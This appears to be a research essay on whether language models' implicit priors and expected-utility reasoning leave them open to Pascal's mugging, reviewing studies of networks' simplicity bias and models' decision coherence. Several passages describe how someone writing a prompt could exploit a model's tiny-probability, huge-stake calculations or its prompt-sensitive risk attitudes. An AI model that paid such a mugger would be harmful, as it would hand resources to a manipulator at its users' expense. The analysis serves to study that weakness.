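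### Where the analogy fails

The experiments with past results test how models use information in a prompt, not how they learn during training. When Gemini reads that a gamble has just yielded 10 points, its weights don't change, and the result is lost once the conversation ends. A model could therefore average a list of payoffs perfectly even if rare rewards had almost no influence on it during training. It could also ignore all but the last line of a list even if its training had included many rare events.

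A language model also learns from an enormous number of descriptions, including lottery odds, insurance tables, textbook problems on expected value and discussions of Pascal's mugging. In this way, it is more like someone who has read widely about gambling than a bee or a student pressing buttons. Even if it never receives a reward for a one-in-a-billion win, it can read that such wins happen and learn from examples how to multiply the prize by the odds.

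The mugger's offer is a description. Hertwig and Wulff point out that descriptions can tell people about unlikely events, and even about things nobody will ever experience. They also cite evidence that presenting an event can make it seem more likely. For example, imagining committing a robbery and getting arrested raised people's estimates of the chance that this would happen. Repeating a claim can also increase confidence in it, whether or not it is true. A mugger who describes his powers vividly and keeps insisting on them might benefit from both effects.

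A language model that resembled people who learn odds from experience would tend to ignore the mugger's chance of success, while one that resembled people who read stated odds might give that chance too much weight. The best reasoning models in the 2026 study resembled neither group, because their choices stayed close to those that maximize expected payoff whether they read the odds or learned them from experience. An agent that still chose this way at a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and valued each life equally, would pay the mugger.

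The mugger's odds are too small to show a model as a list of past results, because a list with a single success would need about 10²⁰ entries. The model has to accept the mugger's stated probability or make its own estimate.

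## Whether trained networks' implicit priors resemble the universal prior

To estimate the mugger's honesty for itself, a model needs a starting point, which for an ideal reasoner is its prior. Nobody writes a prior into a neural network, but its predictions reveal how much weight it gives to different hypotheses, and this weighting is its implicit prior. The universal prior penalizes long programs too little to offset the stakes that a short description can specify, and a network whose implicit prior worked the same way would have the same weakness.

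### How a network acquires a prior

Suppose a network learns to predict coin tosses. Nine in ten training sequences come from a fair coin and the rest from a coin with two heads, but the sequences aren't labeled by coin. After three heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives the two-headed coin a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8), or 47%, so the best forecast is a 74% chance of another head. A network that has learned to predict as well as possible gives this forecast. It behaves as if it had started with a 10% prior for the two-headed coin, although none of its weights need equal 0.1.

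Pedro Ortega and colleagues showed in 2019 that this holds in general. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out the formula. Let *w*(ν) be the share of training sequences that come from environment ν, and ν(*x*) the probability that this environment produces the sequence *x*. The best predictor is the Bayesian mixture

ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*(ν) × ν(*x*)

Language models train on log loss, which charges −log₂ *p* bits when the model gave probability *p* to the symbol that came next. The average loss of any predictor ρ is

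average loss = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid. D(ξ‖ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits that ρ incurs by differing from the mixture. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Minimizing loss therefore pushes the network towards the mixture, in which each environment is weighted by how often it occurred in training. If the environments were random programs, the mixture would be Solomonoff's.

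### A bias towards simple functions

Networks are also biased towards simple functions before training. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this bias in small networks that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated a function's complexity, *K*, from how well its list of 128 outputs compresses.

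The probability that a random network computes a given function fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the function's complexity. The universal prior falls with program length in the same way. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows at about the rate 2^*K*. These effects roughly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. By contrast, a function chosen uniformly at random from the whole set would almost certainly be complex.

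This bias helps explain why networks generalize. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any training set of this size, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakened the bias and made the networks worse at learning simple targets. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one.

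This result gives only weak support for conclusions about a mugger's claims. The probabilities vary over about 38 orders of magnitude, but 100 million samples can't directly measure anything much rarer than one in 100 million. The complexity measure is also cruder than program length. It detects repeated patterns, so it would count the digits of pi as complex even though a short program prints them. The mugger relies on the same kind of brevity, using a few symbols to specify something whose simplicity pattern-matching can't detect.

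### Networks trained on random programs

The most direct way to give a network the universal prior is to train it on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning Universal Predictors*, using a programming language with seven instructions. They trained several kinds of network to predict the programs' output one symbol at a time. These included Transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that carries a memory from symbol to symbol.

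Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, which they calculated from shortened versions of the programs. All the networks had a loss below this limit, and the larger ones were further below it. But the limit is loose, so a network can beat it and still predict much worse than the ideal predictor.

A second experiment used data from Markov sources, in which the last few symbols determine the odds of the next one. A known algorithm computes the ideal mixture for these sources, so the networks could be compared with it exactly. The largest Transformers and LSTMs matched it almost perfectly on sequences of 256 symbols, the length they had trained on. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed badly and the LSTMs did better, while the exact algorithm works at any length. Young and Witbrock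 (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the Transformers may have failed because of how they encoded positions, since their training included no positions beyond 256.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review this work and related experiments. In one, the networks predicted tosses of a coin whose bias changed at unannounced moments. Over 256 tosses, their total loss came within about 0.01 nats of the ideal predictor's, or 0.014 bits. For large language models, which have no exact ideal to compare with, the evidence is indirect. Chinchilla, a text-trained model with 70 billion parameters, can compress image data to 48.0% of its original size and speech to 21.0%. The specialized formats PNG and FLAC manage 61.7% and 30.3%. (These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which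 is far larger than the data.)

Genewein and colleagues take this as evidence that language models are approximating Solomonoff induction, but they say the gap is still large and will never close entirely. They also cite a study by Falck and colleagues in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian forecasts must meet. They stress that the theory gives no guarantees outside the training distribution, where a network's behaviour depends on its architecture.

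### What training leaves out

Even the networks trained on random programs were exposed to only a small part of the universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells and cut its output at 256 symbols. A program that needed longer to simulate its victims could not contribute to the training data. These limits wouldn't exclude a program that simply printed a description of an enormous stake, but such a program probably wouldn't appear among the samples. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all, so a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ had a chance of about 5 × 10⁻²³ of appearing at all.

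Language models train on far more data, but most of it is human writing, not the output of programs chosen by coin tosses. A theorem in *Learning Universal Predictors* partly answers this objection. It shows that the mixture is still universal when programs are drawn from almost any computable distribution that gives every finite program a positive probability. Genewein and colleagues use this to argue that training on varied human text resembles training on a heavily biased universal distribution. They admit that even vast collections of human text don't cover the output of every program, so the theorem's condition isn't met.

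The bias also matters more for the mugging than for ordinary prediction. In human text, the weight of a hypothesis depends on how often people write as if it were true, and far more pages feature wizards, gods and genies than, say, the equations of dark energy. A model can learn to tell fiction from fact by context, and presumably does. Still, Yudkowsky assumed that magic powers would start out very improbable because they take a long program to specify, and nothing in the model's training ties the probability of magic to program length.

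Young and Witbrock suggest that a Transformer may be better described as a mixture of simpler machines than as a mixture of all programs. In experiments they cite, Transformers generalized well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on tasks that need expandable memory. Young's later paper, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), adds that Solomonoff's scheme describes prediction of a single sequence and leaves out learning from a training set. The fairer comparison is then with an ideal reasoner that has already learned from the same text as the model. Such a reasoner would know a good deal about con artists but would still be open to the mugging, because de Blanc's theorem allows for past evidence and no finite amount of text rules out every hypothesis with a vast payoff.

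### Comparing language models with an exact prior

Researchers can compute a small version of the universal prior exactly. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) built one from a machine with five instructions: move left, move right, flip a bit, begin a loop and end a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, gave shorter programs more weight, and calculated what a reasoner with this prior should predict.

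The language models were tested on two kinds of question. In one, they received up to eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and had to predict its output for a new input. In the other, they received an output one bit at a time and had to give probabilities for three outcomes: the next bit being 0, the next bit being 1, or the output ending. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the exact prior, while always giving 0, 1 and "end" equal probabilities would score 0.5.

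Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 scored below 0.5 for agreement with the exact prior. Many were still good at finding the right answer. GPT-5.6, for example, answered 86% of the input–output questions correctly but scored 0.33 for agreement. Across the models, accuracy and agreement were essentially unrelated.

This result is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because the prompts never described the machine, so the models had no particular reason to expect its programs. A different machine would give a different universal prior, and for programs this short the choice of machine can matter as much as the programs themselves. Most of the disagreement was also about when an output would end, and the selection of test questions had made the reference prior misleading on that point. But when Ozelim and Zenil looked only at the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 test runs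 still did worse than assigning them equal probabilities.

They also draw a narrower conclusion, which depends less on the choice of machine, that the models' predictions look more like simple symbol statistics, or the output of programs without loops, than like the output of programs with loops. If that is right, it matters for the mugging because loops allow a short program to produce something enormous. A program that can only print one symbol per instruction can't simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people, but it can print the expression "3↑↑↑↑3", which is all the mugger does.

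A related study tests a more specific property of the universal prior. Any mixture that gives a hypothesis weight *w* must give every sequence at least *w* times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, so the mixture's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, however long the sequence. This guarantee makes Solomonoff's predictor good at learning. It also exposes a maximizer with unbounded utility to the mugger, because every hypothesis, however fantastical, has a guaranteed minimum weight in the prior.

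Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, looked for this guarantee in 26 versions of open language models with up to 35 billion parameters. They had the models predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared them with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gave this code a weight of 0.1 would never need more than log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits beyond what the code itself needs.

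After 24 digits of its worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A deficit of 36.5 bits means that the model gave the sequence about a hundred-billionth of the probability that the simple code gave it. At 128 bits, the factor is about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers followed six models for 256 digits. Three settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as if they gave the code a small but fixed weight, while the other three kept falling further behind. (The three that settled also put the most probability on characters other than the three digits, which the researchers discarded, so their apparent stability may be misleading.)

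These were small models that read bare digits without writing out any reasoning, and Zenil and colleagues favour a rival approach that explicitly searches for programs. But on unfamiliar sequences, a model's probabilities can be wrong by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which is the gap between the mugger's 10⁻²⁰ and certainty.

### How little a low training loss guarantees

A network can predict almost perfectly on average and still make errors this large. Li and Teng considered a predictor whose average loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. They measured its error in an environment as the sum, over all symbols and steps, of the squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones. In an environment of prior weight *w*, the ideal mixture's error is at most of order log(1/*w*). The approximate predictor's error can be larger by an amount of order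 η/*w*, and Li and Teng prove that no better guarantee is possible.

To show this, they construct a predictor that fails only after a rare opening, or prefix:

1. Choose an environment that always produces one particular sequence of 0s and 1s. Take an opening stretch of that sequence, and let *q* be the probability that the ideal mixture gives to this stretch.
2. Copy the ideal mixture everywhere except in the *N* predictions that follow this opening. There, give 0 and 1 equal probabilities.
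3. A training sequence begins this way with probability *q*, and each altered prediction adds at most 1 bit of loss. The alterations therefore add at most *qN* bits on average, so a predictor with η bits to spare can spoil η/*q* predictions.
4. In the chosen environment, the opening always occurs. Each spoiled prediction gives a probability of ½ to a symbol that was certain and ½ to one that was impossible, so it adds (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½ to the error. The total is about η/(2*q*).

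If almost nothing else begins with that opening, *q* is close to *w*, and the error is about η/(2*w*). Under the universal prior, infinitely many environments have an opening of this kind.

If *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁻³¹) and η = 0.01 bits, which is roughly how close the networks came in the coin experiment, the predictor can make 1.3 × 10²⁸ bad predictions in a row. At a billion predictions a second, that would take 400 billion years. The total error is about 6 × 10²⁷, whereas the ideal mixture's is at most about 69. Yet this environment is so rare that it adds only 0.005 to the average error over all environments. Li and Teng prove that the average cannot rise by more than about 0.007 when η is 0.01. Because rare environments affect the average so little, a model can do very well on benchmarks and still do very badly in rare situations.

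Their construction makes the predictor underestimate a probability, but a similar one could make it overestimate one. Suppose that after an opening with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the ideal mixture assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a mugger keeping his promise. A predictor that assigned 99% instead would incur less than 7 extra bits of loss whenever the opening occurred. That adds about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ bits to the average loss, which no training procedure could detect.

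The opening doesn't have to be rare. If every training document contained a mugger with a true success rate of 10⁻²⁰, a model that assigned a probability of 10⁻⁶ would have an expected loss only 1.4 millionths of a bit per document higher than a model that assigned the true rate. For a model that assigned 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the difference would be even smaller, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits per document.

Low training loss therefore puts almost no limit on how high or low a probability a model assigns to fantastical hypotheses. Finite data make the problem worse because, as Li and Teng point out, a learned predictor may give zero probability to something possible that never occurred in its training data.

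They also show that training more often on a rare family of situations improves the guarantee for that family. If offers like the mugger's appear in one document in a billion, a model with an average excess loss of 0.01 bits per document could have an excess loss of up to 10 million bits on each of them. If developers raised the share to one in a hundred and the average stayed the same, the excess could be at most 1 bit. That would make the model good at predicting the muggers in its training data, but somebody would still have to decide how often those muggers told the truth.

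### Whether confidence falls as fast as the stake grows

The mugging depends on how the probability a network gives a claim changes with the stake, so the network's prior doesn't have to match Solomonoff's. Suppose a model gives a promise to save *N* lives a probability of *c* × *N*^(−*a*), where *c* is the probability for a promise to save one life. The expected number of lives saved is then *c* × *N*^(1−*a*), so raising *N* helps the mugger only if *a* is less than 1. If *c* is one in a million and *a* is 0.5, a promise to save 10³⁰ lives has a probability of 10⁻²¹ and an expected value of a billion lives. If *a* is 1, the expected value is a millionth of a life.

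*a* may be too small in language models, because the probability they give a piece of text depends on its words and digits, not on the quantities those stand for. "10³⁰⁰ lives" is only one digit longer than "10³⁰ lives". In this respect, a model's prior over text resembles the universal prior.

However, the probability that somebody will make a claim differs from the probability that the claim is true. A model may assign a fairly high probability to a character in a story promising to save 10³⁰⁰ lives, and a very low one to a real stranger being able to do it. Researchers can estimate the second probability either by asking the model for a number or by measuring the probability it assigns to a continuation in which the promise comes true. The two estimates may differ, since promises by magical strangers come true more often in stories than in life.

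To measure *a*, researchers would keep the mugger's story fixed and vary only the stake, say from 10 lives to 10¹⁰⁰. To resist the mugging, the model's probabilities would have to fall by at least a factor of ten for every tenfold rise in the stake. The test would also have to include stakes large enough to show whether the probabilities stop falling. A model that answered "one in a trillion" to every sufficiently absurd promise would still be vulnerable, because the mugger could make up for the low probability by naming a larger number. The experiments with short programs and strings of digits come close to measuring a model's prior directly, but they varied the complexity of a sequence, with nothing at stake, so they don't provide an estimate of *a*.

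We also can't infer from a bias towards simplicity how a model will judge promises larger than any it has seen. Suppose a model has learned from ordinary promises, with stakes of up to a billion lives, that a promise of *N* lives has a one-in-a-million chance, divided by *N*, of being kept. It could apply the same rule to larger promises, or it could give every promise above a billion lives the same probability, one in 10¹⁵. Both rules are short and fit everything the model has seen. For a promise of 10³⁰ lives, the first gives an expected value of a millionth of a life and the second gives 10¹⁵ lives.

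A reasoning model can also work out a probability in writing instead of relying on its first impression. Its training text probably includes Hanson's leverage penalty, and a model that applied that penalty would divide its confidence by *N*, whatever its implicit prior. A model that instead recalled Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions of large numbers might reduce its confidence by only a few bits.

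## How closely language models' choices fit expected utility

After assigning a probability to the mugger's claim, a model still has to weigh it against the stake and act on the result. Several groups have tested how language models do this, and mostly found that more capable models' choices fit expected utility more closely, though nearly all the tests use everyday odds.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

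The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

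They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. In each comparison, the chooser in effect draws one number from each curve and picks the outcome with the higher number. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the formula gives 92%. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce all the choices. If a model's preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of means would reproduce them well.

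Larger language models' choices matched expected utility more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

An agent can rank outcomes consistently without valuing gambles at their expected utility, so Mazeika and colleagues also offered models gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices, then compared it with the average utility of the gamble's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The average difference shrank as models got larger, including for events without stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of particular candidates winning. Across models, the difference for such events had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on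 MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this result. The distance between two outcomes' fitted utilities depends on how often the model switches between them when asked to choose, and these distances might not have predicted its choices between gambles.

A related test used 20 small scenarios in which a starting state led to a good or bad ending with some probability. Larger models valued the starting states more nearly in proportion to the expected value of their endings. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted implausible probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The models were probably relying on what they had already learned about work and promotions.

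Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the mean and spread of each outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations. In the larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is evidence that a network represents how much it favors an outcome, which an explicit maximizer would have to do. But the probes read one outcome at a time, so they provide no evidence that the network multiplies utility by probability or uses utility to choose.

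Averaging over both orders also makes the models look more consistent than they are in use. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option came first. It preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000, so Mazeika and colleagues interpret picking the first option as a way of expressing indifference. They are probably right, since averaging the two orders improved the fit for many models. But in use, the options appear in only one order, so the model's choice can still depend on that order.

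### What the scale of the utilities leaves open

The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3. These units are arbitrary, because multiplying every mean and spread by ten, or adding 100 to every mean, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Any finite list of outcomes also has a highest utility. The fitted utilities therefore can't show whether a model's utility is bounded.

The range is narrow partly because of the method. Once a model picks one outcome almost every time, comparing the same pair again doesn't show how much more the model values that outcome. With spreads of 0.5, a difference of 3 between the means implies the same choice more than 99.99% of the time, and a difference of 3 million would produce practically the same results. Comparisons with outcomes that fall between the two can help measure the difference, but the result still depends on how noisy the model's choices are.

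Suppose the asteroid, which causes global devastation, had a utility of −3, the kayak 0 and the best outcome on the list 3. An expected-utility maximizer with these utilities would be indifferent between receiving the kayak and a coin toss between the asteroid and the best outcome. It is hard to believe that any of the models would choose this way, but the average error over many gambles could be small even if none did.

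Mazeika and colleagues studied how utility changes with quantity by fitting the curve *a* × ln(*N*) + *b* to models' utilities for *N* units of a good, such as lives saved in a particular country. The fit was often very close. The curves implied, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A logarithm has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. Each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of utility, so saving 10³⁰ lives is only 30 such steps better than saving one. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of those 30 steps is worth 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ of a step. To make the same chance worth one full step, the mugger would have to promise 10 to the power of 10²⁰ lives. Yudkowsky's 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than that, so an agent whose utility stayed logarithmic for any number of lives would refuse the offer of 10³⁰ lives but could still fall for the original mugging.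 These choices don't show whether GPT-4o's utility stays logarithmic that far.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

To predict an agent's choices under uncertainty, we need to know its beliefs as well as its utilities. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's answers to many questions about the same case.

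They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the hidden werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats, and one asked for a plain decision. The other twelve stated a decision rule or payoffs in one of three equivalent ways:

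- Act if the probability is above a given threshold.
- Treat a missed case as *r* times as costly as a false alarm.
- Take a bet that wins *r* points if the event occurs and loses 1 point otherwise.

With *r* = 9 and a probability *p*, the bet's expected gain is 9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1. This is positive when *p* is above 10%, so maximizing expected gain leads to the same decisions as using a threshold of 10%.

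Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers, and that a higher number always made acting more likely. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate for domains and ways of stating the payoffs that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting. Adding a second hidden number didn't help. Simply asking the best models for a probability was enough to recover over 90% of the predictive performance.

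When the prompt called the decision a bet, weaker models often needed to be more confident before acting. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose decisions also came closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

These results are the strongest evidence so far that capable models act as if they maximize expected utility. But the prompts supplied the payoffs, so a model that followed instructions well would pass regardless of its own values. The study therefore helps show whether a model's choices can follow expected payoffs, but provides no evidence about whether the model's own utility is bounded. Smolin and Wilder also leave open what computation inside the model produces the pattern.

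The probability a model gives for a case can change from one attempt to the next. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, two of the less capable models, reasoned about the same case several times and gave several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Such differences change few decisions at everyday odds, but in a Pascal's mugging they could determine whether the model pays.

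### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If fitted utilities represent goals, a model should work harder for outcomes with higher utilities. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utilities with the method from *Utility Engineering*, using outcomes such as saving people of a certain nationality or religion, saving animals, and adopting a policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

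The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. In the table, 50% means that changing the outcome had no effect.

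| Change in the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The difference between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes was no larger than chance would produce, and it didn't grow with the gap in utility. Letting the models reason before writing didn't change this. The plea's success shows that the models could have written texts the judges preferred. Those texts were longer and used rarer words, so the judges' preference was partly for style, but a model could have adopted the same style to win.

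This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the fitted utilities are goals. Writing a better essay takes a model almost no extra effort, and the chance that the sponsor is real must be far greater than 10⁻²⁰, so a system that multiplied that chance by the value of the lives would write the best essay it could. It might also do its best for the low-ranked outcome, which would explain the tie. But then its essays should have been better than those written with nothing at stake, and they weren't, even when the prompt promised to save 1,000 lives.

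The harmful outcomes did have an effect, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect more likely came from a trained aversion than from a calculation of consequences. They didn't test the newest frontier models. They also cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

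Other evidence is also mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, the models' persistence depended on who would receive the money, which suggests that preferences can sometimes affect effort. By contrast, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preferences that best explained models' play in strategic games placed less weight on the other player's payoff and on the environment than the preferences the models showed in one-off questions.

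A model might therefore choose saving 10³⁰ lives over keeping 5 dollars when a researcher asks which it prefers, but not pay when it controls a real account. It might also choose to keep the 5 dollars when asked, then pay when the account is real.

### Training models to follow the rule

Developers can also train models to be coherent. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) studied six small models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 200 cases from 20 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. In one case, a student has passed none of his first-year courses, and the model has to decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout. The model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or 9.1%.

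The researchers first asked five times for the probability alone and averaged the answers. They then presented the decision in a fresh conversation and asked for both a probability and an action. When the untrained models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given.

Mentioning the payoffs also shifted the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. The payoffs were no evidence about the student, so they would not have changed an expected-utility maximizer's probabilities. The measure ignores direction, so we can't tell whether higher stakes made the event seem more or less likely, which we would want to know when judging vulnerability to Pascal's mugging.

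Written reasoning made some of the models much more coherent. When the prompt told them to estimate the probability and compare expected values, Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models made only 5% to 8% of their decisions against their stated probabilities. A model that does this is an explicit maximizer while it follows the prompt, provided that the written calculation determines its answer. But written reasoning also enables these models to multiply a tiny probability by a huge payoff, which is the calculation that Pascal's mugging relies on.

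Yamin and colleagues trained each model on its own probabilities and the actions that maximized expected utility given them. Some versions learned to give only the answer, and others to write out the calculation. The versions that gave only the answer improved in every comparison and did about as well in subjects left out of the training as in those included.

The models had more trouble with new kinds of payoff. Each case could appear as an insurance decision, a bet, a financial trade or one of five other problems with the same threshold. When training left out one class of problem, the versions that gave only the answer still erred on 16% to 43% of problems in that class. Three of the models that had learned to write out the calculation did worse on unfamiliar classes than they had before training, when they were only prompted to reason. They had apparently learned to handle particular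 kinds of problem more than they had learned a general rule. A demand from someone who claims to run our simulation is further from insurance and betting than anything in these tests.

The models could also learn to notice when a problem lacked the information needed to make a decision. In another experiment, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half the problems. Untrained models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of problems. After training to give direct answers, they were correct in 85% to 99.7%. This habit might help against a mugger, who names a stake without giving any good reason for a probability, but the models were trained only to notice missing costs.

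### Where the choices depart from the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms directly. They tested completeness by asking each question in both orders, and transitivity by looking for cycles among three options. To test continuity, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in 5-point steps, and checked whether the model switched only once. To test independence, they mixed the same third prize into two options and checked whether the preference stayed the same.

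Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. But the prompts for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximize the model's monetary gain. A high score on those two axioms is therefore evidence that a model can follow that instruction, and only weak evidence about its own preferences.

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, no such instruction when they measured its attitudes to risk, and its choices still followed expected value closely. They weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated and were consistent with valuing money almost in proportion to the amount. This fits Ge and colleagues' results for reasoning models. It contrasts with GPT-4o's logarithmic curves, though the GPT-4o study used different models, goods and methods.

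Qwen3-4B departed from the theory in other ways. Its selling price for an object it owned was lower than its buying price for the same object, whereas people usually ask more than they would pay. It also strongly preferred a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds, the pattern that Elga and Gustafsson argue is exploitable.

A few words in the prompt could change Qwen3-4B's attitude to risk. When Tak and colleagues told it to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled. When they told it to act angry, it took more gambles, including some with a lower expected value than the safe option. A mugger writes part of the prompt, so he could try to exploit this. Acting afraid wouldn't necessarily protect a model from a threat, because refusing to pay may look like the gamble.

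Irrelevant details can also affect how strongly a model prefers one option. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But an option's position in the list could change its appeal, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change the strength of the preference between the first two. These shifts could change the choice when the decision was close.

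All twelve models were averse to risk, and Buchanan and Foster could train one to have a chosen level of risk aversion. If that aversion is modelled as a penalty for each unit of standard deviation, even a tiny penalty would lead a model to refuse the mugger, because a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives has an average of 10¹⁰ lives and a standard deviation of about 10²⁰. But the same rule would reject the offer even if it were free, so it is no better a guide at such odds than the curves fitted in Ge and colleagues' study.

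Language models' probabilities may also break the rules of probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a statement was true and, separately, whether it was false. The two probabilities should add up to 1. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B missed 1 by an average of 0.12 when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.29 when the researchers calculated them from its chances of answering "yes" or "no". By the second method, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, missed by 0.06. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 passed this kind of test almost perfectly, so not all language models have this fault.

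### The range of odds and stakes

None of these experiments tested anything close to a Pascal's mugging. The table shows the probabilities and stakes in the three experiments that varied both most systematically.

| Study | Probabilities | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Thresholds from 5% to 33% | One error 2 to 19 times as costly as the other |
| Yamin and colleagues | Thresholds from 9% to 91% | One error up to 10 times as costly as the other |
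| Tak and colleagues, risk test | Chances of winning from 30% to 70% | $10 to $100 for certain, or a prize of up to about $383 |

The lowest threshold in the table, 5%, is 5 × 10¹⁸ times the mugger's probability of 10⁻²⁰. *Utility Engineering* includes much larger stakes, such as the asteroid, but it puts them on the same six-unit scale as everything else. On that scale, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of going from the worst outcome to the best is worth 6 × 10⁻²⁰ units. An experiment that infers utilities from a few thousand noisy choices could not detect so small an amount, so a language model that ignored such chances would fit expected utility just as well as one that weighed them correctly.

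The measurements of belief also have a limited range. Smolin and Wilder raised any reported probability below one in 10,000 to that level when fitting their formula, so an answer of 10⁻²⁰ would have counted as 10⁻⁴. Li and colleagues rounded Qwen's probabilities to two decimal places to match Jev's.

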